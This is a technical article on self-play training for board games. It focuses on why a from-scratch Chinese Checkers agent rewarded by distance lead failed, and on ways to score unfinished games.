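# Self-play training in board games when the reward measures progress and not winning

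## How a program learns a board game from its own games

In self-play, a computer program learns a game by playing against itself or its own earlier versions. It needs no human teacher or records of human play. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the method from Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which reached world-class backgammon in 1992 using some hand-written heuristics, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without heuristics or human games.

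The program needs a reward, which is a signal that separates good games from bad ones. In most board games, designers can simply reward winning and nothing else. Choosing a reward is harder in games where a beginner almost never wins, so designers have sometimes rewarded progress instead, such as moving pieces closer to the goal.

### The AlphaZero loop

The board games considered here have two players, who take turns and can both see the whole board. The games are zero-sum, meaning that the two players' results always add up to zero. A game moves through a series of positions until it reaches a terminal position, where the rules end play and fix the result. This result, written z, is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A terminal position that the rules define as won for one side is called a win state.

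The standard modern method for self-play comes from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its program, AlphaZero, started from random play, knowing only the rules, and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It combines a neural network with a tree search.

The network takes in a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and a single number v, its estimate of z. In AlphaZero, one network produces both outputs, though people often call them the policy network and the value network. The network's weights are random at the start of training, so both outputs are noise.

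The search looks ahead from the current position. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before every move, and each simulation walks down a tree of possible continuations. At each position on the way it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value that earlier simulations found behind that move, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c sets how adventurous the search is. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation arrives at a position that is new to the tree, the network supplies a v for it; if the game is already over there, the rules supply the true result. The search then works that number into the averages of all the moves along the path, with the sign flipped at every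 turn because the players alternate.

After the last simulation, the share of visits that each move received forms a new probability distribution, π. It is usually a better guide than p because it favours moves that still looked good after some look-ahead. AlphaZero draws its move from π and does the same for the other side until the game ends and the rules give the result, z. It then stores every position with its π and an outcome label, which is z from the perspective of the player whose turn it was. A game of 80 moves yields 80 training examples, all with the same result but with alternating sign.

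Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the following loss small:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows with the error in the predicted result. If the network predicted v = 0.2, the term is 0.8² = 0.64 if the player won and 1.2² = 1.44 if the player lost. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so it moves the network's first guess towards the search's result. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large, and its c is a separate constant from the one in the search. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which produces a better π, and the cycle repeats.

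A single game's result is a crude label for a position, because the winner may have blundered on move 12 and the position after the blunder still gets a +1. Averaging over many games makes up for this. Squared error is smallest when v equals the mean of z, so if players in some kind of position go on to win 70% of the time and lose 30%, the network's best output is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Silver and colleagues used 44 million games for chess, generated in nine hours with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, their program won 28 games and drew the other 72. Papers in this field mostly report such strength as an Elo rating, which is computed from game results so that players with equal ratings are expected to score evenly, and a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

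Information about who won under the rules enters this loop only through the label z and the terminal positions that the search happens to reach. Everything else the network learns from is its own estimates. In a variant given in Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the loss uses the search's value estimate instead of z, which leaves terminal positions as the only source. If the information about who won is missing or misleading, nothing else in the loop can correct it.

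### Learning from a reward after every move

Some self-play programs do without search and adjust the policy directly with a policy-gradient method, most commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Murphy sets out in detail. The program receives a reward r after each move, usually zero. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The advantage A of a move is the return the program can expect after playing it, minus the return it can expect from the position on average. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy, estimates A for each move, and then makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To limit the change from each batch, it maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where ρ is the new probability of a move divided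 by the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a good move from 0.10 increases this average only until the probability reaches 0.12, so one lucky batch cannot overturn the whole policy. In self-play the opponent runs the same policy, and the learner treats it as part of the environment.

PPO can use a reward after any move, but the AlphaZero loss uses a single result, z, for the whole game. A designer who wants to reward progress with AlphaZero therefore has to define that result in terms of progress.

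### Why paying only for the win is enough when games end

A network learns little from a single number at the end of a long game if its opponent is far too strong. A beginner network that trained against a master would lose every game, so every position would be labeled −1. The network's most accurate prediction would then be −1 for every position, so no move would look better than any other.

A beginner that plays against itself has an opponent of exactly its own strength. Ignoring draws and the advantage of moving first, each side wins about half the games, and every game labels the winner's positions +1 and the loser's −1. If one side wins with probability q, the variance of its label z is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 for equal players and about 0.04 when one side wins 99 games in 100. Some of this variance is luck, particularly between two random players. But even random players win somewhat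 more often from better positions, and the network can learn this over enough games. The two sides also stay evenly matched during training, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

Plaat describes this as a curriculum, an ordering of training situations from easy to hard, which self-play produces without anyone designing it. He credits it for the speed of AlphaGo Zero, which trained in days. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, took weeks or months. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two programs also differed in their networks and in much else.

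A program rewarded only for winning can learn from its own games only if they finish. Othello games always do, because each move adds a disc to the board and discs are never removed. The board has 64 squares, four of them filled at the start, so even two players moving at random reach a result within 60 moves. In a game without such a limit, random play may never finish, and the program would learn nothing from even a thousand unfinished games because none of them has a winner.

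### Chinese Checkers on a small board

In the full game of Chinese Checkers, two to six players race ten pieces each across a star-shaped board. *Towards Understanding Chinese Checkers* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reduces the game to a size that a small research group could train on, with two players, six pieces each, and a diamond-shaped board of 49 slots, seven along each side. One player's pieces start packed into the bottom corner and the other's into the top corner.

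A player moves one piece per turn. The piece can either step to an empty neighbouring slot or hop over another piece, belonging to either player, into the empty slot opposite. After a hop, it can keep hopping as long as another hop is available. A row of well-spaced pieces, which players call a bridge, can let a piece cross most of the board in a single turn. Pieces are never captured, so all twelve stay on the board. The first player to fill the opposite corner with all six of their pieces wins.

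Pieces may also move sideways and backward, so a game may never end. A backward move is sometimes the right one. Liu and colleagues show a position in which one player is at most five moves from winning and the other can win in four, but only by first moving a piece back to serve as a bridge. The second player loses by instead making the move that gains the most ground.

Sensible games on this board last about 45 moves, with about 30 legal moves per turn, which makes more than 10⁶⁶ possible sequences. The board's geometry also gives a natural measure of progress. The diamond has 13 rows from corner to corner. A player's six pieces start on the first three rows and must finish on the last three, a combined distance of 56 rows.

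### Three ways to pay

A win-only reward, also called a sparse reward, is given only at the end of the game, for winning or losing. Without a discount, the program has no reason to win quickly. Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three cells and a reward of 1 just beyond one end. With a discount factor of γ = 1, meaning no discount, a step from the middle cell towards the reward is worth the same as a step away from it, because the program can always turn round later. With γ = 0.9, the step towards the reward is worth 0.9 and the step away is worth 0.73.

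A shaped reward, also called a dense reward, adds a bonus during play for whatever looks like progress. The program receives r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the designer's bonus. The program may learn to collect the bonus at the expense of winning. In Murphy's example, a football-playing program that gets a bonus for each contact with the ball may learn to touch it over and over rather than try to win.

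Distance-based rewards in a race game use progress across the board in one of two ways. A shaped reward gives a player some reward for each row gained. A distance-decided result applies when a training game reaches its move limit, a cap on length set by the designer, before either player has won. It depends on the distance lead, meaning how much further one player's pieces have advanced than the other's. If the lead is big enough, the player in front gets +1 and the other gets −1, the same as for a win and a loss.

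Suppose a game on the small board reaches its limit with one side 40 rows forward and the other 35. Under a win-only reward, both players get 0 because neither has won. If distance decides the result and the required lead is less than five rows, the player ahead gets a full win, with the same outcome label as a player who has filled the far corner. A shaped reward of one point per row gives the players 40 and 35 points. These rewards do not cancel, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and both players can increase their rewards at the same time by advancing, regardless of who fills the far corner first. A designer who wants to keep the game zero-sum has to reward each side for the change in its lead instead.

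## The Chinese Checkers experiment in which rewarding distance failed

Liu and colleagues tried to build a strong Chinese Checkers program without records of human play. Their main agent first learned to imitate a simple greedy rule, then improved through self-play. For comparison, they trained another agent from scratch. Because random players rarely finish a game, they determined the winner of its training games by distance. This agent won none of its 100 games against the main agent.

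### The run from scratch

The network has about 247,000 weights. It takes the last three positions as input, and its policy output covers 294 moves, one for each combination of a player's six pieces and the board's 49 slots.

In the from-scratch run, these weights started out random. In each round of training, called an episode, the program played 180 games against itself, with 175 simulations before every move. The games yielded about 7,000 training examples, and the network trained on them five times before the next episode. The opponent was a stored version of the same network, which Liu and colleagues replaced with the newest version whenever the newest one won often enough.

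Each game began with an allowance of 100 moves. If either player increased the number of its pieces in the goal corner, the allowance grew by another 100. If 100 moves passed without such an increase, the game stopped. A game could therefore run for several hundred moves if pieces kept slowly entering the corners.

After the game stopped, the distance lead decided the result. A lead of more than three rows earned +1, and a smaller one meant a draw. Rows come in whole numbers, so winning took a lead of at least four. (Liu and colleagues do not define the result for a lead of exactly three, which presumably also meant a draw.)

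They describe this as the rule for any game that terminates, which would include games that a player won. Read literally, the rule would give only a draw to a player who filled the far corner while the opponent was two rows short. This may just be loose wording.

The distance reward was meant to distinguish good moves from bad ones early in training, when a win-only reward would have been 0 almost everywhere. The search could detect a filled corner as a win, but it was unlikely to reach one from a typical early position. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 900 ways to play just the next two moves, and 175 simulations cannot cover even those.

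Liu and colleagues trained this agent for about two days, including time spent generating games. The loss fell slowly and fluctuated a lot, and by the end it showed little sign of falling further. The agent then won none of the 100 games in the match.

That result puts the agent's true win rate against the two-stage agent below about 3%, a gap of 600 Elo points or more. The agent may still have learned something, since a mediocre player would also lose every game to a much stronger one. Liu and colleagues don't report matches against random moves or the greedy rule, which would have shown how well it played.

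### Four rows out of 56

A lead of four rows is small compared with the length of the race. Number the board's 13 rows from one player's home corner, and call that player Blue. The corner has one slot on row 1, two on row 2 and three on row 3, so Blue's pieces start with row numbers that add up to

1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14.

The far corner has three slots on row 11, two on row 12 and one on row 13. Once Blue has filled it, the row numbers add up to

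11 + 11 + 11 + 12 + 12 + 13 = 70.

Blue's pieces therefore have to advance a total of 70 − 14 = 56 rows, regardless of which piece ends up in which slot. The opponent, Red, has to advance the same distance in the other direction. A step forward gains one row and a hop forward gains two, so a piece can open up a four-row lead, 7% of that distance, with a chain of two hops. If it does so on the last move before the game stops, a level game becomes a win.

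Here are two positions in which a game could stop, with the rows counted from Blue's side:

| | Blue's pieces are on rows | Red's pieces are on rows | Rows advanced (Blue, Red) | Result for Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished | 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 11 | 55, 48 | +1 |
| Barely started | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 10, 6 | +1 |

In the nearly finished game, Blue has five pieces home and the sixth is one row short, blocked by a piece Red has left on the last slot. In the barely started game, Blue has covered less than a fifth of the distance and has no piece near the goal, and Red is four rows behind.

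Blue gets +1 in both cases, the same as it would for filling the corner. These labels look odd, but a network may still be able to learn from them.

### The agent that imitated a greedy rule first

The two-stage agent also relied on distance, but in a different role. Liu and colleagues store the board as a 7-by-7 grid, in which Blue starts in the bottom-left corner and heads for the top right. If a piece goes from grid row a and column b to grid row a′ and column b′, its forward distance is

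Ψ = (a − b) − (a′ − b′).

The difference a − b runs from 6 in Blue's home corner to −6 in the far one, which gives the 13 rows of the diamond. For example, a hop from (6, 1) to (4, 1) has Ψ = 5 − 3 = 2. The greedy player always makes the move with the largest Ψ and breaks ties in favor of the piece furthest behind.

This player is good at finding long chains of hops, which people often overlook. But it never plans or blocks, and it moves a piece backward only when it has no other move. Experienced human players beat it easily. It is useful for training mainly because its games end, usually after about 40 moves.

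The greedy player also doesn't search, so two processor cores could generate 5,000 of its games in about two minutes. Self-play with tree search took 12 processors about two hours to generate 180 games, which is more than 1,600 times slower per game.

In the first stage, the network learned from these greedy games. Its policy target split the probability equally among the moves with the largest forward distance. Its value target was +1 or −1, depending on who went on to fill the far corner. Occasionally the pieces blocked each other and a game did not finish. Liu and colleagues threw those games away, so every outcome label in this stage came from a real win.

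The greedy player repeats itself, so they also varied the games. Half started with the pieces in random places, and another 30% started with a few random moves. They kept only around 4% of the positions. They stopped the first stage before the network had fully converged, so that self-play could still change how it played.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this stage. In the text, Liu and colleagues report generating 15,000 greedy games in each of 100 epochs, or 1.5 million games, but their table of settings lists 15,000 games in total. The larger figure is probably right, because it fits the 40,000 to 50,000 training examples they report per epoch. If each epoch had 15,000 games of 40 moves, doubling the positions by mirroring the board and keeping 4% of them would give 48,000 examples. Over 100 epochs, the reported range adds up to 4 to 5 million examples.

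In the second stage, the network improved through self-play with tree search, again with 180 games per episode and 175 simulations per move. The labels were still +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no draws. In one run, the network learned a counter-strategy specific to its own initial version. Earlier versions had won very few games against that opponent, but wins rose sharply at version 46. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by penalising large weights more heavily and training for only five epochs on each batch of games.

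The finished agent won 271 of 300 games against the greedy player and lost 28, with one abandoned. Against a proficient human player it won 63 of 100 and lost 32, with five abandoned. The human result is weaker evidence than the result against the greedy player because it comes from a single opponent, and because Liu and colleagues also used games against a human during training to help judge whether a new version was overfitting.

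Most of the agent's strength was probably there before self-play began. In a side experiment on varying the starting positions, Liu and colleagues trained a network only on greedy games, with the same mix of starts, and let it use tree search in its matches. It won 77 of 100 games against the greedy player. The full two-stage agent won 90%, so self-play seems to have added about 13 percentage points. The other 77 came from imitating a distance rule and using some look-ahead.

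Distance worked here as a guide to moves. It produced sensible games that reached the far corner, and the network could then learn from those games what a won position looks like. The from-scratch run also used distance to define winning.

Liu and colleagues observed that the agent rarely makes several locally poor moves in a row to reach a better position later, and they suspect that this is partly because of the guide's greedy games. But the agent also learned some habits that the greedy rule lacks. It breaks up bridges that the opponent is building, and it sometimes keeps four pieces together to stop the opponent from hopping over them, even when advancing would gain more ground.

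### Two explanations and many differences

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why training from scratch failed. One is that the distance rule does not provide "a consistent win state". A player who is far enough ahead gets the same reward in very different final positions, which in their view makes the training signal inconsistent and ambiguous. The two positions in the table illustrate this problem.

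They also blame a shortage of data. Almost every game ran until it hit the move limit, which had to be high enough for one player to build a clear lead. These long games were slow to generate, so the agent had few to learn from.

The shortage of training examples looks severe. Liu and colleagues do not report how many episodes they ran in the two days. If each one took two hours, as in the two-stage agent's self-play, there were 24 episodes, with about 4,300 games and 170,000 training examples. The real numbers were probably lower, because games that run to a limit of 100 moves or more last at least twice as long as sensible ones. Even 170,000 examples would be fewer than the network's weights. The two-stage agent saw about 25 times as many examples before it played its first game against itself, and AlphaZero's chess training used about 10,000 times as many games.

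Much of the data also went unused. The 180 games yielded about 7,000 examples, or 39 per game, although a game that reached the limit contained at least 100 positions. Liu and colleagues sampled positions at random to avoid examples that were too similar, which may explain most of the difference.

The two runs also differed in several other ways:

| | From-scratch run | Two-stage agent |
|---|---|---|
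| Network at the start of self-play | Random weights | Already imitates the greedy rule |
| Examples before self-play | None | Probably 4 to 5 million |
| Examples per self-play episode | About 7,000 | About 18,000 |
| What decides a game | Distance lead when it stops | Filling the far corner |
| Draws | Yes, if the lead is small | None |
| Move limit in self-play | 100, extended after progress | 100 |
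| Opponent in self-play | Stored version, replaced after enough losses | Best version so far |
| Learning rate and weight penalty | Adjusted, values not reported | Reported |

The two agents differed in too many ways for their match to show how much harm the reward did. Liu and colleagues could have trained another network from random weights for the same two days with a win-only reward. It might well have failed too, since hardly any of its early games would have had a winner, and then the distance rule would not look like the main cause. They could also have continued training the network that had learned from greedy games, using distance-decided results. If it had got worse, that would have been good evidence against the rule. They ran neither experiment, and they describe only one from-scratch run, so chance could also have affected the result.

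My reading would be different if the from-scratch agent had trained on millions of games and still lost every time.

 With only a few thousand games, the shortage of data could account for the whole result.

### Later agents trained from scratch

According to Sturtevant's *On Strongly Solving Chinese Checkers*, the 49-slot board with six pieces a side is common in research. It has about 170 trillion positions. Sturtevant has computed the result under perfect play for every position on several smaller versions, up to a 6-by-6 board with six pieces and 2.3 trillion positions, but not yet for this one. The first player can force a win from the start in every version he has solved.

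Because the smaller boards are solved, researchers can use them to check what a program has learned through self-play. In *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*, Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021) trained an AlphaZero agent from scratch on a 4-by-4 board with three pieces a side. They counted any game still unfinished after 50 turns as a draw, even if one player was ahead on distance. Many early games ended that way, but by the 12th round of training the first player won every self-play game, as it should under perfect play.

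At 800 games a round, that took up to 9,600 games on a board with only 320,320 positions. Liu and colleagues' agent had perhaps 4,300 games, on a board with around 500 million times as many positions. This makes the data explanation more likely, although the comparison is rough because a network does not need to visit every position to play well.

It is also much easier to win on the tiny board. A game there can end after three moves, partly because Ahmad and colleagues count a goal corner as won once pieces of either colour fill it and at least one belongs to the player trying to reach it. (Under that rule, Blue would already have won the nearly finished game in the table above.) When they followed every reply open to the opponent, even an untrained network with tree search won about 89% of the possible games as first player. After training, it won about 98%.

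*Evaluating AlphaZero in a Strongly Solved Game* (Karki, 2024) came closer to the 2019 experiment. Karki trained an agent from scratch for about three days on a 5-by-5 board with six pieces a side, a game with 9.6 billion positions. Playing first, the agent then won between 96 and 100 of 100 games against an opponent that used the game's solution. That opponent moves at random while it is losing but exploits any move that gives away the win.

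Karki made endless games less of a problem by allowing only forward moves in self-play. If every move gains at least one row, each player runs out of distance after at most 32 moves on that board. The restriction also removes backward moves that can win a race on the larger board. His agent shows that training from scratch on real results can work with six pieces, at least when players cannot move back and forth during self-play.

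His labels were also noisy. Only about 74% of the outcomes in the training data matched the solved result for the position, mostly because players made mistakes later in the game. The network's predictions for positions it had seen still became more accurate than the labels. A network can therefore learn despite many wrong labels, at least when each label comes from a game that somebody actually won.

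Two other projects are harder to compare with the 2019 run. *Efficient Learning in Chinese Checkers* (2024) reports a 100% win rate on a small star-shaped board, but only against opponents that move at random. *katagomo* (hzyhhzy, 2025) adapts a strong open-source Go program to dozens of other games and includes a Chinese Checkers version released in 2024. Its description doesn't give the board size or the way it scores unfinished games. In 2024, Karki still listed the 7-by-7 board among the extensions for future work.

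## Games that do not end, and how to score them

Karki's agent and the 2021 agent learned Chinese Checkers from scratch on boards much smaller than the one in the 2019 experiment. An untrained agent is far more likely to win by chance on a small board.

### Why random play rarely wins

Random moves in Chinese Checkers, unlike those in Othello, do not bring the game closer to an end, because nothing is captured and a player can usually reverse a move on the next turn. A piece that reaches the goal corner by chance is likely to leave before the others arrive, and a player needs all six there at once to win.

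In most games, random play usually produces a winner. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains language models by self-play on computer-generated games, found that random players produced a winner at least 90% of the time in the basic version of 26 of its 29 game families. The project rejects games that random players only ever draw, so its collection leans towards games that end with a winner. Three of its 336 variants still ended in a draw in nearly every random game, because random moves rarely complete the pattern that decides the result. Chinese Checkers has a similar goal, which is to place six pieces on six particular slots.

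Counting arrangements gives a rough idea of how rare a random win is. One player's six pieces can stand on the 49 slots of the 2019 board in

49! / (6! · 43!) = 13,983,816

ways, and only one of them wins. If random play visited every arrangement equally often, a move would complete the goal about once in 14 million tries. The opponent's pieces do not change this ratio, since they are as likely to obstruct one arrangement as another. Three pieces on a 16-slot board have only 560 arrangements, so the same reasoning gives a win every several hundred moves.

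These figures are good only to an order of magnitude. The pieces start at the wrong end of the board and need time to spread out, so wins are even rarer early in a game. Some arrangements are also harder to reach than others. When moves are reversible, as many moves lead into an arrangement as out of it, and long random play visits each arrangement roughly in proportion to that number. A packed corner has only ten moves out, because the three pieces in its front row can each step out in two directions and the two pieces behind them can each hop out in two. A typical position has about 30, so a random win on the larger board is closer to once in 40 million moves.

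Even by the more generous figure, only about one game in 140,000 finishes if games stop after 100 moves. A training episode in the 2019 experiment had 180 games, so at the start of training, when the network played more or less at random, an episode had about a 1 in 800 chance of containing a win. Competent players finish faster. In Nijssen's 2013 thesis on search in multi-player games, strong programs averaged 57 moves per game of two-player Chinese Checkers with six pieces each on a 73-slot board.

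Designers of tree-search programs faced the problem of games that do not end before value networks became common. Their programs evaluated a position by playing it out to the end with quick, partly random moves. Nijssen and Winands, in *Playout Search for Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Multi-Player Games*, warn that in slow games such as Chinese Checkers, these playouts may produce mostly "futile results". One of their remedies is to choose the move that brings a piece closest to home, with a random move 5% of the time. The random moves also break up loops of players moving back and forth. Sturtevant, in *Multi-Player UCT*, cut the average three-player playout from 200 moves to 80 by always choosing the move that made the most progress. With the same number of simulations, the program with shorter playouts won 81% of games against the older version. As with the greedy player, distance was used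 only to choose moves, and the winner was still determined by the rules of the game.

### What counts as a win

Under most published rules, a player wins by moving every piece into the opposite corner. A spiteful opponent can make this impossible by leaving one piece at home all game. Sturtevant quotes one suggested remedy, under which a player loses if their pieces are trapped in their own starting corner. It doesn't work, because the opponent can leave the piece on the outer row of the corner, where nobody can trap it, and choose not to move it.

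Sturtevant and Nijssen both use the looser rule that Ahmad and colleagues later adopted. Only one of the pieces filling the goal corner has to be the player's own, so a player blocked by an opponent's piece that never left the corner can fill in the spaces around it.

This rule also makes random wins far more common. Any six of the twelve pieces on the board can now fill the corner, which gives 924 combinations instead of one. Only the combination in which all six belong to the opponent does not count. The chance is therefore 923 in 13,983,816, or about 1 in 15,000. The same calculation works for other boards:

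| Board | Pieces a side | Chance of a win if all pieces must be one's own | Chance of a win under the looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 6 | 1 in 13,983,816 | 1 in 15,150 |
| 5 by 5 | 6 | 1 in 177,100 | 1 in 192 |
| 4 by 4 | 3 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 29 |

Liu and colleagues required all six pieces in the winner's corner to be the player's own. If their from-scratch run contained about 4,300 games of 100 random moves, this rule would most likely have produced no wins, while the looser rule, which also counts the opponent's pieces, would have produced nearly 30. On average, though, half the pieces in the winner's corner would have belonged to the loser, so the network would have learned little from these wins about bringing its own pieces home.

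Under the looser rule, a player could lose on their own turn by moving a piece back into their starting corner and filling it for the opponent. Sturtevant rules this out by declaring a position illegal if the player to move has already met the winning conditions.

A more elaborate blockade is also still possible. The slot at the tip of a corner can be reached only from the corner's two outer edges, so a player who keeps four pieces on those edges and leaves the tip empty can permanently keep the opponent out. The corner never fills, and the blocker keeps the game going by moving one of the two spare pieces. Sturtevant makes this illegal too, by forbidding any position in which one player's pieces keep the other from reaching an empty goal slot. He concedes that such positions might arise in normal play against weak opponents, and that his rules may miss some cases. Both caveats matter for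 self-play because the players are weak for much of the training.

Some games have no winner when both sides play perfectly. In one of Sturtevant's examples, each player has two pieces home and a third in the middle of the board, six moves away. If Red advances its middle piece first, that gives Blue a hop, and Blue gets home in five moves and wins. Neither player wants to advance first, so both shuffle the pieces already home.

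He found no existing rule for this, so he proposes that a game is a draw as soon as any position repeats. Positions in which a draw is the correct result are rare on reasonably open boards. They make up 0.2% of all positions on the 6-by-6 board with six pieces a side, but 16% on a 4-by-4 board with the same number of pieces, where three quarters of the slots are full.

A repetition rule would end many training games without a winner. If two players each choose at random among 30 available moves, both will undo their previous moves about once in 900 tries. That alone would end roughly one in ten games within 100 moves. Liu and colleagues used a test for pointless repetition that needs less computation. If the last 16 moves had fewer than six different destinations, they inferred that at least one player was moving in a short loop. This test can miss longer loops.

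### Learning from real wins on a tiny board

Ahmad and colleagues trained their 4-by-4 agent under this looser rule for 50 rounds (40,000 games), with 256 simulations before every move. Only real wins counted, and games that hit the 50-turn limit were draws.

Those draw labels were always wrong, because perfect play never leads to a draw on this board. The solver found that the first player wins from 154,726 positions, loses from the same number, and draws from none. The wrong labels seem to have done little harm, probably because real wins were so common. If each position were an independent random arrangement, 50 turns would produce a winner about 80% of the time. The true figure for random play is probably lower, because successive positions are similar. Under the strict rule, the same calculation gives only 9%.

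In the test against every possible reply, the agent moved first and used 1,024 simulations per move:

| Rounds of training | Share of these games that the agent won | Different positions reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 147,813 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 45,390 |
| 20 | 98.0% | 22,633 |
| 30 | 97.5% | 35,272 |
| 40 | 97.6% | 25,236 |

Training removed most of the untrained agent's failures and narrowed games to a much smaller set of positions. The improvement stopped after round 20, when Ahmad and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its earlier value, so the lower learning rate may have caused the plateau rather than a limit of self-play.

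Self-play made the agent look stronger than it was. By round 18 the network correctly predicted the result of every position it met in self-play, but about 2% of the test games did not end in a win. The network was also noticeably less accurate over all positions than over those its own strategy could reach. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the agent might be losing only against bad moves, which it rarely saw in training.

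After round 20, self-play games shrank to about five turns. Ahmad and colleagues believe the second player had learned that it was bound to lose, so it rated every move as equally bad and stopped choosing moves that would prolong the game. It apparently could not make the game last 50 turns, which would have earned it a draw.

The failed 2019 run differed from this one in its board, win rule and reward, so comparing the two cannot show how much the reward mattered. Repeating the 4-by-4 run with results decided by distance would test this using little compute. Because the 4-by-4 game is solved, comparing the network's evaluations with the solution would show exactly which positions it had learned to misjudge.

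### Four ways to score a stopped game

A move limit keeps training going, but some games then end without a winner. The designer can count these games as draws, discard them, or score them using either the value network's estimate or distance.

The choice matters most for a player who is behind. Suppose that Blue is far behind, and that out of 100 games from such positions, Blue wins 10, loses 60 and drags out the other 30 to the move limit by keeping a piece at home. The value network learns the average label, which depends on how the designer scores those 30 games:

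| Treatment of stopped games | Blue's label in the 30 stopped games | Value the network learns for Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0 | −0.50 |
| Discard | None | −0.71 |
| Value estimate | The network's estimate for the last position | −0.71, if the estimate is accurate |
| Distance decides | −1 | −0.80 |

(The third figure assumes that Blue is about as badly off when the game stops as before. The value v must then satisfy v = (10 − 60 + 30v)/100, which gives −50/70.)

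AlphaZero treated overlong chess and shogi games as draws, and scored overlong Go games by a standard set of Go rules. It could do this for Go because the winner is decided by a score. Chinese Checkers has no such score, so a designer who wants a winner from a stopped game has to invent a way to choose one.

Scoring unfinished games as draws teaches Blue to stall, because dragging the game out is worth 0 and playing on normally is worth about −0.7. As players get better at stalling, more games reach the limit and fewer have a winner to learn from. *GameSmith* describes a similar loss of signal in noughts and crosses, where two good players always draw. This loss did not occur across *GameSmith*'s own collection of games, in which draws stayed between 3% and 15% throughout training.

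*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) trains a program on the opposition game, in which two chess kings try to get past each other to the far side of the board. One side can always win from the start with perfect play, but after a mistake the kings may reach a position where neither can make progress. A draw is the right result in such a position, so the program declares one after a set number of moves. But it also declares a draw in positions that a better player would have won, and the network cannot distinguish the two cases from a single game.

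In Abalone, players push each other's marbles around a hexagonal board, and the first to push six of the opponent's marbles off it wins. The rules allow loops, and defensive play can prolong a game. *Mastering the Game of Abalone using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (Claußen, 2022) stopped games after 200 turns and gave each side a fraction of a win or loss based on the difference in marbles. Most games ended level or with a small lead, so most labels were close to 0, and the standard runs from scratch brought no improvement. These runs were also small, with 60 to 120 simulations per move, so the labels may not be the only cause.

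Claußen then penalized players 0.001 for every turn, to discourage long games. The result was inconclusive, with some sign of improvement. The penalty was probably too small to deter a losing player from prolonging the game, since it added up to at most 0.2 over a full 200 turns, while the penalty for losing was 1.

If the designer discards stopped games, stalling earns Blue neither a reward nor a penalty. Little training data is lost when nearly all games finish. When Liu and colleagues played 20,000 games between two versions of their greedy player, only 326 had no winner. With random players on the same board, discarding stopped games would leave almost no training data.

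A program can also learn to stall without being rewarded for it. The two-stage agent of Liu and colleagues was trained without draw labels, but it sometimes kept its last pieces in its starting corner when its search showed that it was about to lose. This accounts for most of the six abandoned games in its 400 test matches. It probably happened because the search assigns −1 to a loss it finds, but uses the network's estimate, which is usually a little higher, for a line of play that avoids the loss for now. Stalling would have been much less effective under the looser win rule, because the opponent could have filled the corner around those pieces.

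**Value estimates.** Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a program should not confuse a time limit with a real ending if the limit exists only for the convenience of training. Their learning target for a position is

- r, the reward just received, if the task has really ended
- r + γv(s′) otherwise, where s′ is the next position and v is the program's own estimate of its value.

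The second line also applies when the time limit stops the game at s′. The program then learns as if play had continued, which researchers call bootstrapping. An AlphaZero-style program can do the equivalent by labeling a stopped game with the value network's estimate for the final position. Blue then gains nothing by stalling, because a nearly lost position is still scored as nearly lost when the game stops.

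Pardo and colleagues show the difference on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where every move subtracts 1 from the score and each attempt stops after three steps. A program that treated the limit as a real ending always headed for the nearer goal. A program that bootstrapped, adding an estimate of future reward when the attempt was cut off, learned to go for the more valuable one. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained in attempts of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. These tasks had no opponent, so they are only indirect evidence about self-play.

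Bootstrapping also needs reliable estimates, as Pardo and colleagues point out, and a new network's estimates are noise. If no game reaches a win, nothing corrects them. A network that rated every position +0.3 for Blue and −0.3 for Red would exactly match its own bootstrapped labels without having learned anything about the game.

When distance decides the result, Blue can no longer save the game by sitting still. Under the 2019 rule, Blue has to cut Red's lead to three rows or fewer to draw. Blue therefore learns to run forward, even if this leaves its pieces badly placed for filling the corner. Red now has the incentive to stall, because it can keep a piece at home, wait for the limit and get a full win.

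The limit also rewards a last-minute dash. Pardo and colleagues gave the hopping robot the remaining time as an input and rewarded it for distance. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish", though it would have fallen over had the attempt continued. The 2019 network could not time such a dash reliably, because its input did not include the number of moves left.

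Despite these faults, distance was the only one of the four treatments that could have given the 2019 program any training signal in its first games, when almost none ended in a real win.

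## How a distance-decided result weakens the training signal

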